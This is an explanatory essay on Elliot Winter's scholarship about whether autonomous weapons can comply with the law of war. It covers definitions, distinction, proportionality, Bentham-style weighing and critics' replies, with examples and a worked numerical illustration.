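# Elliot Winter on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

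## Who is Elliot Winter, and what does the law of war ask of a weapon that chooses its own targets?

Elliot Winter is a scholar of international law at Newcastle University. He writes about whether armed forces can use autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them, without breaking the law of war. He came to the university from legal practice. According to Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), a briefing on his research, he has appeared in court for the UK and Scottish governments and given legal training to the armed forces. He was a Teaching Fellow when his first article on these weapons came out in 2018, and a Lecturer by 2020. He is now Senior Lecturer in International Law and Director of Employability, according to the law school's staff list, *Academic Staff*, which is a more reliable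 source for his title than the legal news site JURIST. JURIST calls him a "lecturer (assistant professor)" under his July 2026 article and "Professor" at the head of its list of his commentaries.

Winter has examined autonomous weapons under the law of war more or less rule by rule. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), he asked how a machine might assess whether the civilian harm from an attack is proportionate to the military gain, and looked for a method in the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who proposed weighing pleasures against pains. In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), he asked whether a machine can distinguish civilians from combatants as the law requires; he thought the technology of that year could not. A companion article in the *Military Law and the Law of War Review* the same year dealt with the precautions an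 attacker must take. In *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he asked whether the people who write a weapon's code could be criminally liable for what it does. His 2022 article in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* returned to compliance, this time with the principles of humanitarian law as a whole.

*Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a JURIST commentary, discusses how much human supervision these weapons need and what form it should take. Winter also has a book chapter in press with Routledge, *The UK Approach to the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Systems* (2026), subtitled "Diluting the Level of Required Human Oversight".

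### The rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs the conduct of war and protects people affected by it. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting. It consists of treaties, which bind the states that join them, and customary law, which binds even states that have signed no treaty. Customary law develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The central treaty for Winter's work is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, including the basic ones below.

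Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell civilians from combatants and attack only combatants and military objectives. An artillery crew may shell a column of tanks but not the refugees on the same road. A person's protection can change in seconds. A civilian who joins the fighting loses it for as long as they take part, and a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded gains it.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lone sniper in an occupied apartment block is a lawful target, but levelling the block to kill the sniper would almost certainly break the rule. If the block housed the headquarters of an offensive, it would be much less obvious whether levelling it broke the rule.

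Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take beforehand to verify the target, limit civilian harm and, where circumstances permit, give warning. Before bombing a bridge, planners might check recent images for traffic, schedule the strike for an hour before dawn, choose a smaller bomb and warn the people who live beside the bridge.

The duties in IHL fall on people, not weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL, insists on this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 that it reissued with updates in 2026. Additional Protocol I addresses some of these duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon will usually not know which object or person will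 trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's solution is to treat every strike as an attack that begins at activation. Before switching the weapon on, the commander must therefore be satisfied that any strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and at any moment until it stops, allowing for changes that the commander could reasonably foresee. For example, a commander who activates a weapon at noon to circle a valley for three hours must take into account the school bus that will pass through that afternoon.

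The ICRC concludes that a commander can meet this standard only under tight limits on the targets and the surroundings. It concedes that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" begins, so its argument is not yet settled law. The ICRC also has a stake in the outcome because it is campaigning for a new treaty on these weapons.

Winter instead starts with the machine's abilities. In his 2020 article he listed those that distinction requires (observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation) and asked whether machines have them. The two approaches can give different answers about the same weapon. If the human does all the legal thinking in advance, a machine with no judgement might be acceptable on the open sea, where there is little for it to misjudge. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (December 2025) takes this further. It holds that the rule of distinction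 is at its core about uses of weapons, not weapons themselves, and that opponents of autonomous weapons have misread it.

### Checking a weapon before it reaches the battlefield

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I concerns the weapon itself. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself, and no international body checks the result. The article does not require the state to publish it.

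A central question for the reviewers is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. They judge this by the weapon's normal or expected use. A weapon can therefore pass its review and still be used in an unlawful attack, as when a soldier fires a lawful rifle at a crowd of civilians.

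For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC asks whether the designers' description of the target fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensors can detect the features in that description, whether the software triggers a strike reliably, and whether the strike lands where it should. A failure at any of these steps can send fire to the wrong place. Some machine learning systems can also keep changing after activation, so the weapon in the field may differ from the one the lawyers reviewed. The ICRC regards such systems as likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to blind firing.

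### What these weapons are and where armies use them

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", a generalised description of, say, a type of armoured vehicle, and fires if the two match. It may use artificial intelligence for the matching, but doesn't have to. A landmine is a simple example, with weight as its only input, and both Winter and the ICRC accept that it meets the basic description. The ICRC's definition requires autonomy in choosing and striking the target, so it excludes a missile that only steers itself to a target its operator has picked.

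This also distinguishes autonomous weapons from the familiar military drone, which a pilot flies remotely, perhaps from another continent, and which shoots only when a person decides it should. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot strike until a person authorises it, while one with a human "on the loop" strikes by itself as a person watches and can abort. The second kind is still autonomous in the sense used here, because it fires if the person does nothing.

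Winter wrote in 2018 that armies already used autonomous weapons widely for defence. His examples were Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Super aEgis II, a sentry gun. He thought nobody had yet completed a mobile, offensive one, but he expected them soon and pointed to Taranis, an experimental combat aircraft from BAE Systems.

According to the ICRC, armed forces still use autonomous weapons mostly for defence. The targets are typically military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the ICRC cites their record as its reason for not relying on good practice. It also sees these practices weakening as militaries bring AI into targeting,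 develop swarms, widen the range of targets, and buy loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a research institute in Hamburg, reports that autonomous weapons are already being used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, in cities where they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. The two accounts may differ partly because they count different things. The ICRC excludes "decision support systems", software that helps people choose targets but does not itself strike, while a looser definition would include much of that software.

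Winter's recent examples show how easily this happens. In the JURIST commentary he cites Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, and Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. Its classification depends on whether a person must approve the shot, which Winter does not say. Maven connects sensor feeds, weapons platforms and operators to speed up military decisions. It is a good example of AI in war, but under the ICRC's definition it is not an autonomous weapon.

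### The dispute over definitions

States have argued about where to draw the line for a decade, chiefly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The treaty's members agreed in December 2016 to create the GGE, which first met in November 2017. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the GGE has worked since 2024 under a three-year mandate to prepare recommendations for a review conference in November 2026.

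The American definition sets a low threshold. Under a 2012 Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The version Winter quotes in 2026 has "an operator" instead, with no obvious change of meaning. France told a meeting of experts in Geneva in 2016 that the term should imply a total absence of human supervision, with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. Under a 2017 UK Ministry of Defence publication, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction".

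Phalanx selects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, so it meets the American definition. It doesn't meet the French one, because sailors supervise it and can switch it off, and it falls far short of the British one, because it understands nothing. A far more dangerous machine that hunted people through a town by their heat signatures would also meet the American definition, but it would fall outside the French one if it kept a radio link to headquarters, and outside the British one if it lacked understanding.

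Winter took the American wording as his working definition in 2018. He admitted that no weapon is autonomous in every respect, since all depend on programmers, intelligence and other outside help, but he thought the wording captured what was new, the absence of direct human involvement in operation. In 2020 he kept the same low threshold, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. He called the more demanding definitions a "legal wheeze", British slang for a clever dodge. If states wrote new rules for autonomous weapons but defined the term so narrowly that hardly any real weapon qualified, the rules would apply to almost no weapons.

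He had made a similar complaint about the UK two years before. British policy in 2017 promised that weapons would always be under human control. Winter found this less reassuring than it sounded, because the UK had "deftly created a lacuna", a gap in which it could develop weapons that everyone else would call autonomous but it would not. At the time, he considered machine understanding science fiction. AI systems have since become far better at acting on loosely worded instructions. This gives the British test a new weakness, because it provides no way to decide whether a machine that follows such an instruction has understood it.

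It is harder to prove that governments favour a high threshold in bad faith than to show what the threshold does. A government might prefer one simply to keep a future ban away from defensive systems like Phalanx, which protect ships' crews and seldom endanger civilians. Distinction, proportionality, precautions and Article 36 review also apply to every weapon, including those outside the definition. The definition determines which weapons any additional rules would cover, and on that point Winter's objection seems right, because a treaty could exempt supervised missile defences by name without also exempting every machine that lacks a mind.

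In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems considered the question, and Winter gave it oral and written evidence. Newcastle Law School credits him with influencing several of the committee's recommendations, including a call for a clear, operational definition. That claim deserves some scepticism, since universities like to report this sort of influence and, as Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with Caution* (2023) records, the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Still, the committee's conclusions were close to his position. The Ministry of Defence had told it that an overly narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The committee replied, in the summary that the UK Parliament published as *Aspiration vs reality*, that other states and organisations had written flexible definitions and that the UK could too.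 It recommended separate definitions for "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, because a weapon may have autonomy in some critical functions and not in others.

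## Can an autonomous weapon tell civilians from combatants?

The rule of distinction binds attackers however states define "autonomous weapon". Winter argued in 2020 that nobody could obey the rule with the autonomous weapons of the day. He based this argument on the three abilities he had listed: observation, recognition and judgement.

Another of his articles from that year, "Pillars not Principles", helps to explain why he started from a specific rule. Many textbooks and military manuals list humanity and military necessity among the principles of IHL, but Winter, as his title suggests, sees them as supports on which the law rests. Such lists vary. Articles of War's *Reimagining IHL Principles Part I* (2020), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, cites a Dutch manual that includes both, and Articles of War's *Reimagining IHL Principles Part II* (2020) proposes a new list that includes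 neither. This matters for weapons because people often object that a machine has no humanity. If humanity is not itself a rule, lacking it doesn't make the machine illegal to use. A lawyer would have to name a rule that the machine's user would break, and the obvious candidate is distinction.

### Observation, recognition and judgement

P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, describes a robot as a machine with sensors that take in its surroundings, a processor that decides how to respond, and "effectors" that act. Winter adapts this description into his three abilities. For example, a sentry must see a figure at the gate, recognise that it is holding a rifle, and judge whether the person is a guerrilla, a policeman or a farmer worried about thieves.

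Winter concluded that machines could observe at least as well as people, and faster. He cited a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, which he described as 84 by 84 pixels in four colours. (The four were actually successive greyscale frames, which let the program work out which way the ball was moving.) Even with this coarse image, the program beat an expert human player at three of the seven games DeepMind tried. Winter also cited drones that mapped a disused mine as they flew through it.

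Winter drew his evidence on recognition from medicine, retail and security. In one study he cites, an AI system for reading mammograms had a lower rate of false alarms than the doctors who first read them, by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 in the British. Its rate of missed cancers was also lower, by 9.4 and 2.7 points. Software from the Chinese company Malong Technologies sorted product images into categories with 94.78% accuracy, compared with 94 to 94.9% for people. A security product called PatScan could identify some types of weapon, including semi-automatic rifles, with nearly 95% certainty. Winter concluded from these examples that machines had become as good as people at recognition.

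Winter thought judgement was different. His examples were AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had beaten a professional player, and a Danish robot that tells weeds from crops. Both were impressive, but each had a single objective. AlphaGo did not have to weigh a win against the harm it would cause, and the robot did not have to allow for a plant that had stopped being a weed. Soldiers have to make both kinds of judgement.

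### Why appearance does not settle legal status

Recognising what someone looks like is not always enough to tell whether they are a civilian or a combatant. Winter's example is Crimea in 2014, when soldiers in green combat dress without insignia took over the peninsula. Vladimir Putin said at first that they were local self-defence groups and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop, but he later admitted that Russian troops had been there. A machine could have recognised the clothing perfectly and still been unable to distinguish Russian regulars, who are combatants, from residents in army surplus, who might have been civilians.

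Even someone who is clearly a combatant can become protected from attack. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), which covers people who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. An autonomous weapon would therefore need to tell whether a man lying beside his rifle is unconscious or aiming.

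Conversely, civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do sufficient harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. A shopkeeper who points a shotgun at looters does not meet the last condition, even though the act looks warlike.

Winter shows how fine the line between direct and indirect participation can be with the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general whom an international tribunal convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik. In 2008 the appeal judges counted passing on military information for a belligerent's immediate use as direct participation. They counted gathering and passing on such information more generally as indirect participation, which leaves a civilian protected.

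If a man on a balcony watches a column of armoured vehicles go by and phones its position to a mortar crew that is ready to fire, soldiers may lawfully attack him. They may not if he is describing the vehicles for a report that an officer will read next week, and certainly not if he is talking to his sister. A camera would record much the same scene in all three cases. An experienced soldier might notice that shells had landed soon after the man's last two calls, or that half the street was also out on balconies with phones, and draw the kind of inference that Winter calls judgement.

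Winter concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the principle of distinction, and that their lethal use in combat would be unlawful until machines acquired judgement. He thought 2062 was a sound estimate for when AI would reach the human level, a date that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had taken from a survey of experts and used in a book. Winter still saw the same problem in February 2023, when he gave oral evidence to the House of Lords committee. According to Newcastle Law School, he said that AI could recognise images but lacked the advanced reasoning needed to tell combatants from non-combatants.

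### Must the weapon do the distinguishing?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher of war at Hamburg University of Technology, lists Winter among the critics he answers in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Wood points out that a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a child, yet nobody thinks this makes every bombing unlawful. Whoever drops the bomb has to tell them apart. In the same way, a crude anti-tank weapon that might mistake a bulldozer for a tank could be lawful on a plain with no construction nearby but unlawful beside a construction site.

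This is a serious problem for Winter's conclusion as he stated it. Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under his own low threshold, and it can defend a warship against missiles without putting civilians at much risk, even though it has no judgement. A narrower conclusion still holds, that a weapon without judgement is unlawful wherever its user cannot settle in advance the questions that would otherwise require judgement, most clearly in towns.

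Keeping civilians out of the area doesn't remove every difficulty, because enemy soldiers can still surrender or be wounded there. Wood replies that surrender is visible. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, usually by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and he says that some existing systems can already recognise this. On wounds, he relies on the principle that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screaming and must take it into account, while the pilot of a fast jet usually can't hear it. Wood would hold a weapon's user to whatever standard suits the weapon's distance and sensors. One worry is that an army might buy weapons with poor sensors and so have less to answer for. The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm partly restrains this, but it doesn't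 protect wounded soldiers.

For civil wars, where fighters may not wear uniforms, Wood recommends that a weapon hold its fire until someone does something plainly hostile, such as aiming a gun at soldiers. It would then not fire on the man on the balcony, whomever he was calling. This is a good answer to the Strugar problem, but the army would give up many targets it could lawfully attack. The weapon must also recognise whom a gun is aimed at, to avoid shooting the shopkeeper.

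Wood's most contentious example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, but it would also kill three to five of the civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander must use the drone because it spares more people.

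The lower death toll is a strong reason to prefer the drone, but the argument depends on treating the building as the only target. The drone picks out people one by one, and the commander knows beforehand that it will pick out a few cleaners. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks, so the single attack is the launch, which the commander directs at a military objective. The ICRC agrees that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, but it requires every strike that follows to be lawful. On that view, using a drone that predictably singles out cleaners is unlawful, even if it kills fewer of them than the bomb. If Wood is right, a weapon needs much less judgement than Winter thought.

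### Which human is the standard?

Winter's abstract compares machine judgement with "our own". Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, objects in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics who make this comparison imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts accordingly. He draws on decades of psychological research to argue that soldiers in combat are seldom like this.

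Heller discusses a hypothetical case from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons. Two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Human Rights Watch expects a human to understand the scene and a machine to detect two armed people and a third person charging. Heller replies that if the guns are visibly toys, the task is object recognition, and that if the mother shouts "put your toys down", it is speech recognition, which a machine may do better than a soldier who doesn't know her language. He concedes that a human would be better at recognising play if the guns look real and her words are unclear. But he adds that a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die, and is looking at fifteen-year-old boys may well shoot.

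Heller is right that having an ability is different from using it under fire, and Winter's article mostly addresses the first. A machine also has no life to protect, so it can wait for a better look before it shoots. But Heller compares an exhausted recruit today with a machine he expects in the future, and his claim that it is "only a matter of time" before the machine complies with the law better is a forecast. To test it, an army could show soldiers and a machine the same footage from real engagements, give them the same time, and count how often each would have fired on someone it should have spared.

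### The trouble with the evidence on recognition

Wood and Heller reject Winter's conclusion, but they share his confidence in machine recognition and rely on some of his evidence for it. Heller takes the 94.78% figure and the PatScan figure from Winter. When Wood writes that machines can already identify uniforms, he cites a 2016 think-tank report and the page of Winter's article that reports the Malong result. That result was for sorting pictures from the web, and Winter's source for it is a press release. Much of what Winter reports about PatScan comes from the website of the company that sells it.

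The score is also less impressive than it looks, because the contest that Malong won counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses, and a weapon has to act on its first. Reading mammograms is an even easier test, because hospitals take them in a standard way, the patient holds still, and nobody is trying to fool the software. On a battlefield there is smoke, darkness and camouflage, and the enemy wants to fool the machine.

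Even a true 95% might not be nearly good enough. Suppose a drone scans 1,000 people in a town, 20 of them carrying rifles, and classifies both the armed and the unarmed correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 19 of the 20 armed people and 49 of the 980 unarmed ones, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags will have no rifle. A soldier who was right 95% of the time would initially make the same proportion of mistakes, but might look again or ask someone. A well-designed machine would need to do something similar.

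According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*, Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, told the Lords committee in 2023 that an algorithm she had tested mistook a cat for a dog. A peer who had recently mistaken a dog for a cat remarked that people make such mistakes too, and Yusef replied that the peer hadn't shot the animal.

### Machine judgement in late 2026

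Winter's premise that AI systems pursue one narrow objective was open to doubt even in 2020, since an objective is a score and a designer can build several concerns into it. AlphaGo's main limitation was its lack of any knowledge of the world beyond the board, which the leading models of late 2026 have in abundance. A single model can write software, prove theorems and carry out a day's skilled work from loosely worded instructions while balancing several requirements. It can also explain, from a written description of the balcony case, why the man's status depends on who is at the other end of the call.

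The 2062 date also looks much too late. Leaders of the big AI laboratories, including DeepMind, now talk of human-level systems within a few years. They have a commercial interest in saying so, and they don't all mean the same thing by it, but 2062 would still look too late if they were wrong by a decade. Winter made the unlawfulness of these weapons depend on the state of the technology, so his objection may soon lapse. He also didn't need human-level AI for his argument, since a weapon could judge who is a lawful target without being able to do everything else that people do.

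Still, a model that reasons well about a written case has been given the relevant facts. The weapon over the balcony has only a moving image and perhaps some sound, and however intelligent it is, it can't know what the man is saying if the microphone doesn't pick it up. Good judgement would then mean recognising the doubt and holding fire, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Machines can do this in principle, but somebody has to choose how much doubt should stop a shot, and an army that wants results will be tempted to set that threshold high.

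The strongest models also run in data centres. A loitering munition that has lost its radio link to jamming can only use a model that fits on board, which will usually be smaller and less capable. Every copy of that model has the same weaknesses. If the enemy finds that a certain posture or piece of clothing makes the weapon mistake a civilian for a fighter, or the reverse, the same trick will work on every copy until someone changes the software. A model's results in mathematics or programming are of very little use for estimating how often that would happen.

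## Can an autonomous weapon weigh civilian harm against military gain and take the required precautions?

Even if a weapon could identify every civilian in a building, that would not settle how many of them an attack may lawfully kill. In the command-centre example in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood avoids this question by stipulating that the target is worth up to twenty civilian lives. In a real attack, someone has to work out that figure, and Winter asked in 2018 whether a machine could do it.

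Winter claimed that proportionality is a utilitarian principle, one that judges an act by the balance of good and bad it brings about. He thought machines could not judge what is proportionate but could apply judgements people had already made. People could therefore decide in advance how much each kind of gain and harm counts and write those values into the software. The weapon would then calculate the balance without needing to understand proportionality.

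Winter expected machines to lack judgement for decades. He relied on a survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of "high level machine intelligence" at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

### What driverless cars could and couldn't teach

Makers of driverless cars also have to decide in advance whom a car should harm if it cannot avoid harming someone. A Mercedes-Benz manager said in 2016 that the company's cars would save the person inside. Winter rejected this model for weapons, which have no passengers. A rule that always favours one side also conflicts with the duty to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

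Winter found Germany's approach more promising. A government ethics commission drew up twenty rules for automated driving, which put human life above animals and property and forbid carmakers to give weight to a person's age or sex. They also allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, and Winter saw this as the start of a utilitarian solution. He does not mention that the rule allowing this also forbids setting victims off against one another, as a utilitarian calculation does. (He dates the report to June 2016, but the commission published it in June 2017.)

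The commission also concluded that no general rule could settle a choice between one life and another. Winter interprets the rules to mean that the car hands such choices back to the driver. An autonomous weapon may not have the time or a working radio link to hand them to a human, so he needed a method that covered these choices too.

### Bentham's calculus

Bentham proposed adding up the pleasures and pains an act would bring to everyone it affects. If the pleasures outweigh the pains, the act is good. Winter substitutes military gain for pleasure, and the harm an attack causes for pain.

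The law already settles some of what counts as gain or harm. Killing civilians never counts as a gain, while civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property all count as harm. It is less clear how to treat gains that are partly political, or whether psychological harm counts. An international claims commission upheld an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station partly because the attack pressured Eritrea to accept a ceasefire, which is a political gain as much as a military one. Winter wants states to include all gains and harms by default, since leaving some out would distort the result.

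Winter applies the same reasoning to how far ahead the attacker should look. On a narrow view, the gain from destroying a tank is the lives and property that the tank would otherwise have destroyed. Many states, including the UK and Canada, also count what the strike contributes to a wider attack or operation. Winter accepts this broad view, but only if states take an equally broad view of harm, including the long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. He calls their reluctance "perverse". If an army bombs a power station and counts the effect of the blackout along the whole front, it should also count the people who fall ill months later because the water pumps stopped.

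This is fair to both attacker and victim, but it requires more guesswork about both civilian harm and military advantage. It also stretches the treaty's wording, which refers to a "concrete and direct" advantage. Winter admits that the broad view is controversial.

The sum also needs a common unit, and Winter takes one from the scholars Michael Newton and Larry May. They suggest expressing military gain as lives saved where feasible, so that planners can compare it with lives lost. To show that governments already put figures on life, Winter cites the US Department of Transportation, which valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million in 2016. But that figure is for deciding how much to spend on making Americans slightly safer, and a programmer can't use it to determine how many foreign civilians may die to save one soldier.

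Military gains also do not always consist of lives saved. An army that seizes a bridge to advance may lose more soldiers than if it had stayed put, yet the bridge is plainly a military advantage. To express that advantage in lives, a planner would have to guess how the war would go without the bridge.

For finer comparisons, such as one death against a dozen serious injuries, Winter uses the seven dimensions by which Bentham measured pleasures and pains. He leaves states to decide what each dimension means in military terms, so the examples here are only illustrations.

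| Dimension | What it measures | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | How severe the effect is | A lost leg weighs more than a cut hand |
| Duration | How long it lasts | A hospital loses power for a month, or for an hour |
| Certainty | How likely it is | The target may or may not be in the building |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | The strike prevents shelling tonight, or next spring |
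| Fecundity | The chance that more of the same will follow | Destroying a radar makes later strikes easier |
| Purity | The chance that the opposite won't follow | Killing a commander may bring the enemy new recruits |
| Extent | How many people it affects | The blast reaches one flat, or ten |

Bentham's criterion of propinquity, under which a pain counts for less the further off it is, fits badly with the rest of Winter's argument. Software that followed it would give less weight to a child who dies of contaminated water six months after an attack than to one who dies in the blast, but Winter wants states to stop ignoring such delayed deaths.

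Bentham did not expect anyone to go through this procedure before every moral judgement. Winter replies that "technology has finally caught up with Bentham", because computers can do the calculations quickly. But somebody still has to supply the numbers, which was always harder than the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed drone finds a rocket launcher beside some houses. A strike has a 50% chance of saving 12 lives on the attacker's side and a 90% chance of killing 4 civilians. The expected gain is 0.5 × 12 = 6 lives, and the expected harm is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 lives. The gain is larger, so the drone may fire.

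Now suppose that states have agreed to count civilian harm double. The harm becomes 7.2, and the drone must hold its fire. More generally, if G is the expected gain, H the expected harm and w the weight on civilian harm, the drone may fire only when

G > w × H

Here the answer changes when w reaches 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.67. The launcher, the houses and the drone's sensors are the same in both versions, so the outcome depends on the weight that people chose.

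Winter sees an opportunity in having to assign values to civilian harm and military gain. Lawyers, ethicists and officers could set these values calmly before a war, and a machine with no fear for its own survival would then apply them. States could publish the values and even agree to give civilian harm more weight than the law now demands. He considers this more achievable than a ban on autonomous weapons.

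Winter also claims that quantification replaces subjective judgement with something more objective. This is too strong, because the method moves the subjective choice from a soldier to a committee. The move still helps, since a committee can write its choice down and outsiders can criticise it. But nothing in the method encourages the committee to choose a higher weight, w. A government that feared defeat could set w at 0.5, and every drone in its fleet would apply that value.

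Publishing the weight would also help an unscrupulous enemy. With w at 1, anyone who knew the drone's estimates could work out that placing three more civilians beside the launcher would protect it, since 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Armies keep detailed rules of engagement secret for similar reasons.

The choice of weight matters little where there are no civilians, because H is then zero and a strike with any military gain passes. According to the ICRC, most current uses of autonomous weapons are in such places. The choice becomes important as armies bring the weapons into towns.

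### Is proportionality really utilitarian?

Additional Protocol I forbids "excessive" civilian harm, whereas Winter usually describes the rule as forbidding harm greater than the gain. If the expected gain is 6 lives and the expected harm 6.5, his test bars the strike, but a commander could reasonably argue that harm so close to the gain is not excessive. Software could allow for this by giving civilian harm a weight of, for example, 0.8, which would permit harm up to 1.25 times the gain. But the treaty gives no such number, so a programmer would have to choose one. Winter himself quotes the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who observes that people broadly agree about extreme cases and that the difficulty grows towards the middle, which is where the programmer's limit would fall.

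The proportionality rule also leaves out harm to soldiers, which Bentham would count. If a strike on a barracks kills thirty conscripts, their deaths add nothing to the harm side of the legal assessment. Winter obscures this by treating proportionality together with the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. That ban protects soldiers from being wounded in needlessly cruel ways, but it does not limit how many of them an attack may kill.

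Distinction is even less utilitarian. An army may not bomb civilians to frighten their government into surrender, even if this would end the war early and save lives overall. A utilitarian would have to weigh the lives saved against the lives lost before ruling the bombing out.

Winter considers objections to utilitarianism from Kant and A. J. Ayer, and answers that he need not defend the theory because proportionality "simply is a utilitarian principle". More accurately, proportionality borrows utilitarian weighing and applies it to a restricted list of gains and harms. This correction doesn't affect whether a computer could do the calculation, since it can add up a short list as easily as a long one. But it does weaken Winter's argument for counting everything, which he takes largely from Bentham. If the law is only partly utilitarian, he needs to find support for that argument in the treaty.

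### Values fixed in advance and facts that change

In 2003 an international tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians in Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected if they made reasonable use of the available information. Winter cites the test to show that human judgement has given content to the vague rule of proportionality.

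Preset values could miss changes in a target's military value, even though the weight given to a civilian life can stay constant. A bridge may be worth a great deal while an enemy division needs it to cross a river, and almost nothing once the division is across. A drone with a fixed value for bridges would keep bombing as if the division still needed to cross.

Expected values can also mislead. A 1% chance of killing 360 people gives an expected harm of 3.6 lives, the same as in the launcher example, but a reasonable person would not treat the two strikes as equivalent. They might say that they expected no deaths from the strike with the 1% chance, or they might refuse to take the risk at all.

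The weapon needs current estimates of gain and harm, and the gain depends on military plans that it may not have access to. The 2015 article *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* concluded that these weapons could not make proportionality assessments on their own at the operational or strategic level, that is, for a campaign or a whole war. This is a difficulty for Winter, whose broad view of military advantage calls for that kind of assessment. A commander could give the weapon a value for each target at launch, and a time when that value expires. The calculation would then work, but only as long as the commander's information remained accurate.

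A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) went further in a draft resolution, holding that proportionality depends on values and on interpreting the particular situation rather than on numbers, so some human control is essential. Winter agrees that the values must come from people, but people can supply them long before a strike. The committee's point about interpretation is harder to answer. The committee also thought that well-designed weapons could comply with the rule of distinction, so its conclusions on the two rules were roughly the opposite of Winter's.

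The leading AI models of late 2026 can discuss whether the expected harm from a strike described to them in writing is excessive, so humans no longer need to reduce every judgement to a rule for machines. But such a model learns what to treat as excessive from its training, and nobody has openly chosen how much weight it gives to civilian harm and military gain. Choosing those weights openly was the main attraction of the 2018 proposal. The model's answers are also hard to check. Testers can find out whether a man in a video was holding a rifle, but they have no set of correct answers about what is excessive. At best, they could compare the model's answers with those of a panel of military lawyers who disagree among themselves.

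In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, Craig Martin (2025) responds to difficulties like these by defending proposals to change IHL. He expects autonomous weapons to struggle to apply proportionality reliably and predictably in some settings, but thinks states are unlikely to prohibit them. Winter keeps the existing rule and hopes that states will agree on the numbers. The difference between them is smaller than it seems, because a binding agreement to count civilian harm double would also change the law. A voluntary promise to do so would be fragile, because an army that kept it would give up strikes that its enemy remained free to make, and the temptation to lower the weight would be greatest when the war was going badly.

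### Precautions before and during an attack

The calculation so far considers only one proposed strike. A careful utilitarian would also ask whether another option would do less harm. In IHL, that question falls mainly under precautions in attack, the subject of Winter's other 2020 article, in the *Military Law and the Law of War Review*.

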